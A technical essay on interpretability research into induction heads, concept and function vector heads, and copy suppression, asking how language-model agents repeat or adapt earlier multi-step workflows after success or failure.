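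Changed arguments also make copying harder. If the first attempt ran `migrate --version 42` and the new task calls for version 43, an induction head promotes 42, and other components have to outweigh it. Once the model has written 43, the head may find no earlier 43 to match, and exact matching can stop until a token from earlier in the context appears again. The text around the argument may still be copied. Yan and colleagues masked the questions and answer texts in multiple-choice demonstrations but kept the option letters and the word "Answer:". LLaMA-65B still assigned about as much probability to the letters A to D as before. Replacing the option names and the answer cue with equivalents weakened this tendency considerably. A tool name and its flags might similarly be repeated while the arguments change. If the steps are reworded, exact-token matching has few tokens to match.

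Finally, several workflows may share a prefix. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) placed five three-token episodes in a prompt, with 200 random tokens between them. The episodes had the same middle token but unique first and last tokens. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one episode. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters usually gave the highest probability to that episode's final token, but often gave some to the final tokens of the others. Disabling induction heads often spread the probability more evenly across the five final tokens. Disabling random heads generally had less effect, although disabling 50 or 100 sometimes disrupted the predictions too.

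The surrounding context can also distinguish two occurrences of the same word. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, gave models sentences in which a person would go to France or Spain for one purpose and Germany or France for another, then had them complete "France or Spain or Germany or". In Llama-2-7B, induction heads attended strongly to the second "France" in the original sentence. They attended to it much less when the original read "France or Germany". In a control sentence that repeated "France" without this structure, they did not attend to the repeated word. These results only measure attention, so they don't show that the heads produced the completion.

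### Keeping the steps in order

The most direct test of order is in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), which studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The first prompt listed 500 common words in random order, then repeated one from the middle of the list. They measured the probability of each of the other words as the next token, and averaged over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out associations between particular words.

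Five of the eight models showed a clear peak in probability at the word that had followed the repeated one. Base Mistral favoured repeating the current word instead, and both versions of Llama showed at most a slight preference for the successor. Even the clear peaks were low, which suggests that a single matching token in a random list is a weak cue. Base Gemma gave the successor a probability of about 7%, and base Qwen gave it less than 0.2%.

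Removing 100 induction heads cut the successor's probability in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral from about 4% to 1.4%, while removing 100 random heads raised it to nearly 7%. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads may suppress copying. In the base version of Gemma, removing 100 random heads lowered the probability almost as much as removing induction heads did, from 7% to 0.5% rather than 0.2%.

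The second task is closer to carrying out a workflow. The prompt showed lists of 14 different letters, each followed by an exact copy, and the model had to copy the tenth list. All the lists drew on the same 25 letters, so most letters had appeared in several lists with different successors. The Llama and Qwen models learned the task, but Mistral and Gemma did not learn it reliably. The table shows the probability, averaged over 50 prompts, that after recalling one letter, a model next recalled the letter that followed it in the list.

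| Model | All heads intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The results for 50 heads are good evidence that induction heads help keep a copied sequence in order, especially in the two instruction-tuned models. The results for 100 heads are much harder to interpret, because removing random heads also destroyed most of this ability in three of the four models. The scores also varied widely between prompts.

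The experiment supports the idea that a model can reproduce the order of a workflow by moving from each item to the next, without a separate plan of the whole list. But the prompt contained nine complete examples of copying, and the items were single letters with no new text between them. An agent repeating four commands may have seen only one demonstration, and it has to find its place again after every tool output.

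### Steps within steps

Workflows can also be nested. A release might include a database update, which consists of a backup, a migration and a check. A different step might follow the same check elsewhere, so a model needs to know which larger sequence it is in. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with random tokens in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and repeated some experiments in four other models.

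They first made four orderings of the same eight tokens. Each prompt contained every ordering eight times, shuffled together, for a total of 256 tokens. As with the scrambled Shakespeare phrases, matching a single token was not enough to predict the next one. To add another level of nesting, they made four orderings of four tokens and combined those into four larger sequences. The models then had to predict the order of tokens within a small sequence and the order of small sequences within a larger one. These prompts had 512 tokens.

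All three Qwen models learned to predict both kinds of prompt accurately. With all their induction heads disabled, the two smaller models performed at chance and the largest became far less accurate. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. Some induction heads, mainly in later layers, learned over the course of the prompt to attend to successors from the correct ordering, while others, mainly in earlier layers, did not.

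The later heads depended on what Saanum and colleagues call context matching heads, whose outputs contain information about whether the current small or large sequence matches the previous one. A simple classifier could recover this information from several heads with over 90% accuracy for small sequences. It was less accurate for large sequences, where the information appeared in later layers.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers disabled one context matching head that attended to the preceding token. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost entirely lost its ability to pick the ones from the correct ordering. A chain of heads like the disabled one can pass information forward from progressively earlier tokens, which would let an induction head tell the check inside a database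 update apart from the same check elsewhere.

So token copying can support nested sequences if other heads supply enough context. The experiment is weaker evidence that this works after a single demonstration, because every ordering appeared at least eight times. The repeated sequences were also exact copies.

### Repetition that strengthens itself

Each time a model repeats a sequence, it adds another copy to the context that it can match. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, studied this effect as a fault in text generation, in which a model writes the same sentence over and over. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, then fed it sentences repeated up to 100 times. When the sentences appeared a second time, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they were the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further repetitions,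 then levelled off.

Xu and colleagues called this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences that had a higher probability to begin with. They explain loops by arguing that always choosing the most likely token produces a likely sentence, which the model then has a strong tendency to repeat. The same reasoning may apply to commands that an agent wrote itself, although an agent receives new tool output between repeated calls, which doesn't happen in loops of identical sentences. They reduced the problem by training the model to lower a sentence's probability each time it recurred.

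Yan and colleagues found the same effect in larger models. Repeating a sentence ten times greatly increased its probability in every OPT and LLaMA model they tested, up to 65 billion parameters. The probability approached one even for sentences of random tokens, for which Xu and colleagues had found a weaker effect. Yan and colleagues suggest that the larger models and training sets may explain the difference.

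Later work suggests that more than one mechanism may cause loops. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared loops that arose after ordinary text with loops induced by showing the model the same sequence twice. The model produced identical repeated text in both cases. In Pythia-1.4B, two heads favoured repetition in both conditions, but in the natural loops they reached full strength only after the text had repeated. Other heads favoured repetition strongly in only one condition, and in natural loops many heads each contributed a little. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that natural loops may start through another process and then activate the copying mechanism once the context contains enough repetitions. They inferred each head's role from its output and did not remove heads to test this account.

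## What happens when the steps are the same but the words differ?

A second run rarely repeats the first word for word. Suppose the first task was to move the `orders` database to version 42 with the command `migrate`, and the second is to move `users` to version 7 with a different tool, whose command is `upgrade`. Exact matching now favours the wrong tokens, so if the model still follows the same four steps in order, other components must represent the pattern more abstractly. Researchers have found several groups of attention heads that could do this, but in experiments with word lists, sums and short strings of arbitrary tokens, so applying the results to an agent's commands is an extrapolation.

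### Copying a meaning instead of a token

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy a whole word at once. "Waxwing", for example, can split into three tokens, `w`, `ax` and `wing`. Just before the word begins, a head that copies one token at a time promotes only `w`. A head that copies the whole word should also make `ax` more likely one position later.

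To find such heads, they wrote prompts in which the same random tokens and the same multi-token term appeared twice, and cut off the second copy after the term's first token. They then made a corrupted version by replacing the first copy with unrelated tokens, which left nothing to copy. Finally, they took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the last random token before the term, and patched it into the same position in the corrupted prompt. The head's concept copying score is the resulting rise in the probability of the term's second token, averaged over a set $C$ of 1,024 terms:

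$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Big(P(c_2\mid \text{corrupted},\,h\text{ patched})-P(c_2\mid \text{corrupted})\Big)$$

The model predicts $c_2$ one position after the patch, so the head can affect it only if later layers use the head's output at the earlier position. A second score, for token copying, replaces the term with random tokens and measures the rise in the probability of the very next token. Feucht and colleagues tested four models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and in all of them the two scores' rankings of the heads had little overlap. Token induction heads attend to the next token to be copied, while concept induction heads tend to attend to the end of the next word, where models usually store the meaning of a multi-token expression.

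Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head and had the models continue lists. The prompt gave ten words, followed by a parallel list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. This is what happened in Llama-2-7B:

| Second list | Concept induction heads removed | Token induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms or antonyms | Accuracy fell | Little effect |
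| Exact copies of nonsense tokens | Little effect | Copying failed |
| Exact copies of English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The last row is why this is called a dual-route model. A model can copy an English word either token by token or through its meaning, so it can lose one route and still succeed. It has to copy nonsense token by token because there is no meaning to use, and it has to translate through meaning because the tokens change. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the results of removing token heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

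The most suggestive result for workflows is informal. With 32 token induction heads disabled, Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent but more compact list comprehension instead of copying it exactly. Llama-2-7B similarly paraphrased a sentence. These are selected examples, and 32 was the number at which models paraphrased without completely losing the ability to copy. Still, they show that a model can keep the content of a procedure while losing its wording, which is roughly what replacing `migrate` with `upgrade` requires.

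### Carrying the task

Function vector heads instead represent the task that the examples in the prompt demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. Feucht and colleagues separated this information from what concept induction heads carry by patching heads between translation prompts. When they inserted the outputs of 80 concept induction heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, the model tended to produce the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. When they patched function vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian prompt, the model translated the German prompt's word into English.

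Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function vector heads with ordinary induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head as a function vector head, they first averaged its output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. The score is the resulting change in the model's output for the correct answer $y$:

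$$S_{FV}=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ the head's output and $\bar a$ its average.

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. Function vector heads were generally in slightly deeper layers. But the two scores were related, since in most models the typical function vector head had a higher induction score than about 90 to 95% of all heads.

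That correlation matters when researchers remove heads. Removing the top induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples more than removing random heads did, which fits the earlier results of Crosbie and Shutova. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test but left the top 2% of function vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot, and the difference between the effects of removing each kind grew with model size. In the smallest model, the effects were about equal.

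The measure used by Olsson and colleagues, which compares prediction error early and late in a text, gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. I don't think the accuracy results show that induction heads are unimportant for repeated workflows, because many of the tasks required the model to produce an answer from its own knowledge, such as a capital city. An agent repeating `migrate` has the word in its context, so its task is closer to predicting ordinary repeated text.

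In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads first had high induction scores, which declined as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They conjecture that induction may help some heads develop a more effective mechanism, which then replaces it, although some function vector heads never had high induction scores. Their alternative conjecture is that function vector heads may combine induction with something else, but this is hard to reconcile with the damage from removing function vector heads that have low induction scores.

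### Applying the same change to new values

Some arguments change according to a rule. If each earlier release in the transcript raised the version number by one, the model has to work out the increase and apply it to the current number. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a simpler version of this problem called off-by-one addition. The prompt contains sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and the model has to complete 3+3. Six models all improved with more examples, and the best were nearly perfect with eight. The correct answer never appeared among the earlier answers, so the models could not have copied it.

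Ye and colleagues traced the computation in Gemma-2 9B by path patching, a form of activation patching that restricts where the inserted value can have an effect. They ran one prompt with ordinary sums and another with off-by-one sums. They then inserted one head's output from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run, but let it affect only a chosen target, such as the final logits or the input to one later head. If $F$ is the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7, the effect is

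$$r=\frac{F_{\text{patched}}-F_{\text{off-by-one}}}{F_{\text{off-by-one}}-F_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

An $r$ of −100% means the patch completely restored ordinary addition. One head in layer 39 had an $r$ of −27%. For example, if $F$ were 4 for ordinary sums and −4 for off-by-one sums, patching that head would move $F$ from −4 to −1.84. The model would still answer 7, but by a smaller margin.

Working backwards from the logits, Ye and colleagues found a circuit with three groups of heads:

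- Previous-token heads attend from each example's answer to the equals sign before it. At the equals sign, the model has already drafted the ordinary answer, 2. Ye and colleagues think that these heads record the difference between this draft and the 3 that follows.
- Function induction heads attend from the last equals sign to the answers in the examples, pick up the recorded difference and write "add one".
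- Consolidation heads in the last two layers appear to combine this with other information to settle the output.

The arrangement resembles the basic induction circuit, but the connection Ye and colleagues traced runs through the later head's values instead of its keys. The values determine what the head passes on.

Researchers tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of six function induction heads with the outputs those heads produced on the ordinary addition prompt. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. Each function induction head carried only part of the function. For input $x$, one promoted $x+1$, another suppressed $x$, and a third promoted all digits above $x$. Nine heads together had the combined effect of adding one.

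Removing the same six heads also substantially lowered accuracy when the model had to add two to each sum, shift the letter of a multiple-choice answer, encode letters with a shift cipher, or add in base 8. The model retained some ability in the cipher and multiple-choice tasks, so other components must help. In base 8, a sum needs adjusting only when the last digit carries over, and when both digits needed adjusting, the model got both right in only 16% of cases. A rule such as "increase the version unless the tests fail" has a similar conditional structure, so this mechanism may be poorly suited to it.

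This is strong causal evidence for a narrow class of tasks, all of which involve some kind of shift. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuit is incomplete. They found it using prompts with four examples, on which the model was right only 33% of the time, and used 16 examples for the later tests.

### Putting a new name in the right places

Many workflows use the same argument more than once. An agent might lock `orders`, migrate a schema, and unlock `orders`. To repeat this for `users`, it has to infer from the earlier run that the lock and unlock steps take the same name, and then put `users` in both.

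*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama3-70B could complete a pattern when the tokens changed. Each prompt contained two examples of a pattern and an incomplete third one. In the ABA pattern the third token repeats the first, and in ABB it repeats the second. The tokens were arbitrary and different in each example, but the model was right 95% of the time.

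Yang and colleagues describe three stages. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers compare the tokens within an example and represent each token by its role, A or B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the sequence of roles in the examples to predict the next role. Retrieval heads in later layers then find the token with that role in the incomplete example. For the database workflow, these stages would correspond to detecting that `lock` and `unlock` took the same name, predicting that the same name comes next, and retrieving `users`.

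To separate roles from tokens, they patched activations between prompts in which the same token filled the same position but had a different role. For instance, the last token of an example could repeat the first token in one prompt and the second in the other. Patching the relevant heads shifted the prediction towards the other prompt's rule. Removing the heads at any of the three stages quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while a control that removed other heads from the same layers had to remove almost all of them to get the same result. The first two kinds of head still carried some information about the particular tokens, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

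Symbolic induction heads were largely separate from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.13. Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.82 with function vector scores, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of head are essentially the same on this task. The function induction heads that Ye and colleagues found are another distinct group. In Llama-2 7B, they were in layers 29 to 31, while the known function vector heads were before layer 20.

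A model can also follow these patterns without symbolic induction heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. These models formed symbol abstraction heads, but completed the pattern by storing the two candidate tokens in separate directions of the residual stream, then rotating those directions, depending on the rule, so that the right token reached the output. Swapping the internal representations of A and B made the models follow the opposite rule almost every time if their training data had been varied enough. The swap had almost no effect on models trained on 200 examples, or on data in which each token always had the same role. Networks with no attention heads showed the same sensitivity to the swap. So if a model reuses new names correctly, that is poor evidence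 that it has any particular type of head.

### Does abstract learning need literal copying?

If abstract heads grow out of induction heads, a model that never learned to copy should have trouble with abstract patterns. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tested this by training two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one model, Hapax, training ignored the prediction error on any token that completed a pair already seen in the context, which covered 31.7% of positions. Hapax could still read those tokens but wasn't trained to predict them.

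This greatly weakened copying but did not eliminate it. Hapax was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and most of its ten highest-scoring heads suppressed the token they attended to.

Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks that require producing an answer instead of picking one out of the input, such as naming a capital, forming a past tense or translating a word. In the 2026 revision of the paper, average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for Hapax. Hapax did better on 13 of the 22 tasks with a statistically significant difference. Some answers had appeared among the examples by chance, which gave the ordinary model something to copy. When the researchers excluded such examples, its average fell to 15.1% and Hapax's rose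 to 22.1%. The ordinary model's most striking drop was in sentiment classification, from 64.6% to 2.7%.

Function vector heads and concept induction heads also formed in Hapax, and the model relied on them. This is evidence against a strong version of Yin and Steinhardt's first conjecture, in which function vector heads can develop only after a full set of induction heads. A weaker version could still be true, because some matching remained and may have been enough for function vector heads to develop. The models were also small, and both had low accuracy on many of the tasks.

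The result has limited bearing on workflows because Hapax was much worse at tasks where the answer was in the input, and an agent repeating a workflow often faces this kind of task. When picking the first of three words, for example, Hapax was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. In the repeated workflow, the command `migrate` is in the transcript, and the new name `users` is in the latest request. Only renamed commands and newly calculated values have to come from elsewhere.

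Suppressing copying doesn't make a model apply a rule. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on made-up words with endings for size and number. In one prompt, `-or` meant big, `-il` small, `-um` one and `-nak` many. The examples showed every combination except "big many", which the model then had to form for the new word "wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while imitating the closest example, "big one", gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six clearly favoured the imitation, eight the correct form, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B imitated the example while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

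The researchers continued training a small model while penalizing ten copy-favouring heads for attending to the misleading ending. Those heads almost stopped attending to it, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Another, larger model did learn to write the correct form after training on synthetic documents that contained definitions of endings followed by requests for them. Similarly, if an agent has migrated `orders` in staging and production but `users` only in staging, it might reuse the staging target when asked to migrate `users` in production. Disabling its copying heads might make that error less likely without making the right command more likely.

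### Does "induction" still name the cause?

In ordinary English, induction means inferring a general rule from examples. In that sense, any model that learns from a demonstration performs induction, whatever mechanism it uses. In the narrow sense, the word refers only to the token-matching circuit. Yang, Campbell and colleagues use it in an intermediate sense, to mean predicting the next item from the transitions seen in the context, whether the items are tokens or abstract roles. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) raises the underlying question of whether all learning from context is "fuzzy copying" at different levels of abstraction or sometimes involves a different kind of computation.

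I think a useful test for workflows is whether a head finds the point in the earlier run that corresponds to the current one and passes on information about what came next. Concept induction heads come closest to meeting this test. The prompts used to find them repeated the tokens before the term exactly, so only the copied content was abstract, but in the translation lists the model had to find its place in a list written in another language. Symbolic induction heads also meet the test, but the evidence comes from three-token patterns.

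A function vector fails the test if it represents only the task. Yin and Steinhardt identify function vector heads by inserting an output averaged over many prompts, and such an average can't contain the step that followed `test` in a particular transcript. It could supply later layers with the task, releasing software, but the order of the steps would have to come from elsewhere. Function induction heads are a mixed case because they attend to earlier answers much as induction heads do, but pass on a change to apply, which is the same for every example.

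An unusual order of steps should show whether a model carries over each step's meaning in turn or has only a representation of the task. Suppose the first run deployed before testing, and the second uses new command names. A model that carries over each step's meaning would deploy first again, while one that has only a representation of the task would tend to return to testing first. If the model deploys first, "induction" is still a reasonable name for the cause, though the heads responsible may not be the ones usually called induction heads.

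A prefix-matching score tests for exact matches, so it would miss most symbolic induction heads and many concept induction heads. If a model kept repeating the workflow after researchers removed its highest-scoring heads, that would be evidence against literal copying, but more abstract forms of induction could still be responsible.

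## Can a copying head take account of how the earlier attempt turned out?

In the deployment example, the four commands come before the report on how they went. An induction head copies from the tokens of those commands, and the model's computations at those tokens can't depend on later text. The head therefore can't get "deploy failed" from the place where it finds `migrate`. If the report changes the model's next step, it must do so in some other way.

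### Why the commands carry no trace of their result

This argument follows from the design of the transformer, not from experiments. It applies to any model that processes text from left to right, however it was trained.

Take two transcripts that are identical until position $r$, where one has "succeeded" and the other "failed". Let $x_j^{(\ell)}$ be the residual stream at position $j$ after layer $\ell$. The claim is that

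$$x_j^{(\ell)}(C^{-})=x_j^{(\ell)}(C^{+})\quad\text{for every } j<r \text{ and every layer } \ell$$

Before the first layer, the vector at a position before $r$ depends only on the token there and perhaps on its position number, which are the same in both transcripts. If the vectors before $r$ agree after one layer, they also agree after the next, because an attention head at one of these positions reads only that position and earlier ones, and the feed-forward block works on one position at a time. The vectors before $r$ are therefore the same in both transcripts after every layer. Providers rely on this property when they reuse earlier computation for a growing Codex prompt, as Bolin describes.

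Now consider a head at the decision token, position $i$, which comes after the report. Suppose `migrate` is at position $m$ and another early token is at position $n$. What the head would copy from `migrate`, $x_mW_{OV}$, is the same in both transcripts, and so are the keys $k_m$ and $k_n$. Dividing one attention weight by the other cancels the softmax total:

$$\frac{a_{i,m}}{a_{i,n}}=\exp\!\left(\frac{q_i\,(k_m-k_n)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

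The report can change this ratio only through the query $q_i$. In the simple induction circuit, the query contains only the current token, `test`, which is the same in both transcripts. The only remaining difference is the head's attention to the report itself. If neither "failed" nor "succeeded" matches the query, that attention is negligible, and the head promotes `migrate` equally in both transcripts.

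The derivation applies only to a command and its own later result. In most agent transcripts, `migrate` comes after the output of `test`, so the vector at `migrate` can contain information about whether the tests passed. Similarly, if the agent repeats a failed workflow, it writes the second set of commands after the first failure, so the vectors at those commands can reflect that failure, though not how the second attempt ended.

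The argument also shows that some experiments are uninformative. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a similar proof for two prompts that differ only at certain tokens. Patching the keys and values at those tokens from one prompt into the other, at every layer, must reproduce the first prompt's answer, even in an untrained model. If the two deployment reports had the same length, patching their keys and values at every layer would turn the answer after a failure into the answer after a success. Patching the earlier commands would change nothing. To learn how a particular model uses the report, an experimenter has to restrict the patching to some layers or heads.

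### A verdict before the steps

Suppose the user writes "This attempt failed:" and then pastes the four commands. Because the verdict comes before the commands, attention heads can carry it forward to the vector at `migrate`. The verdict could change the key there, so that an induction head attends to `migrate` less, or the value, so that the head promotes `migrate` less. The usual agent loop appends each result after its command, but a memory record or a summary of an earlier session can put the verdict first.

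A model may have access to the verdict without using it. The closest evidence comes from Gao and Gao, who prompted models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to label sentences. In the prompts, complaints might be labeled "bar" and compliments "foo". In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the vector at the label that follows it. Later heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend to the labels whose class matches that of the new sentence and copy them.

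Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, while keeping its label, lowered the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the other answer by an average of 2.87 nats. For the eight reader heads with the sharpest attention, patching the keys at the label tokens reproduced 0.55 nats of this fall, while patching the values moved the answer slightly in the opposite direction. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect. So earlier text can change which tokens a head selects for copying. A verdict on an earlier attempt could work the same way, although these experiments involved no verdicts.

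If copying heads cause much of the repetition, a failure verdict placed before the steps should reduce it more than the same verdict placed after them. A test has to control for distance, because a verdict placed first is also further from the point where the model might repeat the steps. The prediction assumes that the model has learned to include the verdict in its representations of the tokens that follow. If it hasn't, both placements could have little effect even if copying heads cause the repetition.

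### A query formed after the report

The decision token comes after the report, so the query there can depend on the report. Heads in earlier layers might attend to "failed" and add that information to the residual stream, which the copying head uses to form its query. The copying head could then attend less to `migrate`, even though the key at `migrate` hasn't changed.

Gao and Gao found a signal that works through the query, but it tracks whether any label in the prompt has repeated, not whether anything has failed. When no label repeats, one of the main heads that read the labels in Qwen3-4B puts 91% of its attention on the first token of the prompt and copies almost nothing. In three such heads, adding the repeat signal at the query lowered the first token's score by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels, but widened the gap between matching and non-matching labels by less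 than 0.5 nats. The signal mainly controlled how much these heads read the labels, and had less influence on which label they read.

A record of failure could have the opposite effect. In the earlier five-token example, `migrate` had a score of 6 and the start marker 3, and the head gave `migrate` about 95% of its attention. If a reported failure raised the start marker's score to 7, that share would fall to 27%, and the head would add 0.81 to the logit of `migrate` instead of 2.84. With everything else unchanged, the probability of `migrate` would fall from 0.82 to 0.38, and `rollback` would become the most likely token at 0.46.

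If this mechanism stayed active after the decision token, it would also weaken the copying of flags and file paths that the agent still needs. It also can't distinguish between several earlier attempts on its own. Suppose `pull`, `test`, `migrate` failed and `restore`, `test`, `rollback` succeeded. To favour `rollback`, the model would have to link each report to its attempt and form a query that matches commands from the successful one. The keys could record which attempt each command belongs to, since that doesn't depend on later text. But this whole process takes considerably more computation than matching the token `test`.

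Whether a model develops such a signal may depend on its training. Gao and Gao trained small transformers on an artificial labelling task. When the labelled examples always determined the answer, the models learned the task without a repeat signal. In another version, the answer was unpredictable unless labels repeated. The model learned that version in four of five training runs, and developed the signal in all four. By analogy, a model might learn to copy less after a failure if its training penalised repeating failed commands. The experiments didn't test copying after a failure, so this is only a conjecture.

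### Heads that lower the copied token

An induction head could promote `migrate` after a failure while other heads lower its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers logits like this. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", which has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

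McDougall and colleagues supported this account by analyzing the head's weights. For about 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For about 96%, when earlier layers predict a token, the head's strongest match is that token. The researchers then removed everything the head does except attend to predicted tokens and lower their logits, and this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output across ordinary web text. They use the same mechanism to explain heads found by Olsson and colleagues that match prefixes but lower the logit of the matched token.

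The head activates when the model predicts a token that already appears in the text. Both deployment transcripts meet this condition, so the head might lower the score of `migrate` by the same amount after a success as after a failure. The model would then repeat the workflow less often in both transcripts, but the difference between them would stay small. Copy suppression would make the model responsive to failure only if the failure report strengthened the suppression. This is possible because the suppressing head also forms its query after the report, but McDougall and colleagues don't explain when or how strongly the head activates in different contexts.

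Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads in Qwen3-4B that suppress the most recent label. Removing them increased the model's preference for the correct label by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, but it also left the model biased towards whichever label came last. In an agent's transcript, the most recent command is often the one that has just failed. Heads like these could make an immediate retry less likely simply because the command is recent. An experimenter who saw fewer retries after a failure would need to check the matched transcript in which the command succeeded to rule this out.

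Suppression also complicates ablation, because removing an induction head can make it look less important than it is. When researchers remove a head that promotes a token, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, so they reduce the token's likelihood by less. McDougall and colleagues removed three name-copying heads from GPT-2 Small in a task where the model completes a sentence with one of two names. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

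### Reasoning between the report and the next step

Many agents write reasoning before they issue the next command. A sentence such as "The migration broke the service, so after `test` I'll run `rollback`" comes after the failure report, so the vectors at its tokens can reflect the failure. The sentence also gives an induction head something new to copy. When the model later writes `test`, that token matches both the original attempt, where `migrate` came next, and the new sentence, where `rollback` comes soon after. A head that favours recent text, like one that Saanum and Schulz observed, might then promote `rollback`.

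The wording could also work against the model's plan, because "I shouldn't run `migrate` after `test`" adds another copy of `migrate` to the context. A head that matches tokens without regard to the negation could still promote it, and other heads would have to use the meaning of the sentence. These are inferences from the circuit, but they suggest that an experimenter who wants to isolate copying should compare runs with and without written reasoning. If the model avoids `migrate` only when it reasons first, the induction heads may be working exactly as before but copying from different text.

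### False induction heads

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) is the best-known study of how models copy mistakes from their context. It used 14 text classification datasets, for tasks such as judging sentiment and sorting news articles by topic. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples, and the model had to label a new text. The labels were all correct in one version of the prompt, while in the other Halawi and colleagues permuted them consistently, so that every sports article in a prompt might be labelled "Business".

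GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, averaged 65.5% accuracy with correct labels and 37.4% with permuted ones. Some of the extra mistakes came from following the permuted labels. On datasets with more than two classes, the rate at which GPT-J predicted the specific wrong label assigned by the permutation roughly doubled as the number of examples rose to 40.

To find where the mistakes arose, Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer and reads off a prediction. Accuracy was similar with correct and permuted labels in the early layers, then diverged sharply at what they call the critical layers. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. They then removed parts of the model after layer 16:

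| Part of GPT-J removed after layer 16 | Accuracy with permuted labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Whole layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Feed-forward blocks only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

In GPT-J, the late attention heads accounted for nearly all of the damage that the late layers did. The pattern was much weaker in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. Removing its late layers raised accuracy with permuted labels by less than one percentage point, and removing only the late attention heads lowered it slightly.

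Halawi and colleagues proposed that some of these heads are false induction heads, which attend to wrong labels on similar examples and promote them. They scored each head by its attention from the new input $x$ to the earlier labels $y_i$:

$$PM=\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)=c(x)}a(x,y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)\neq c(x)}a(x,y_i)$$

where $c(x)$ is the true class of an input, $a(x,y_i)$ is the attention to a label and $K$ is the number of possible labels. If the new input is "beet" and the prompt labels every vegetable "sport", a head scores highly by attending to "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic". If each class has the same number of examples, a head that attends equally to all labels scores zero.

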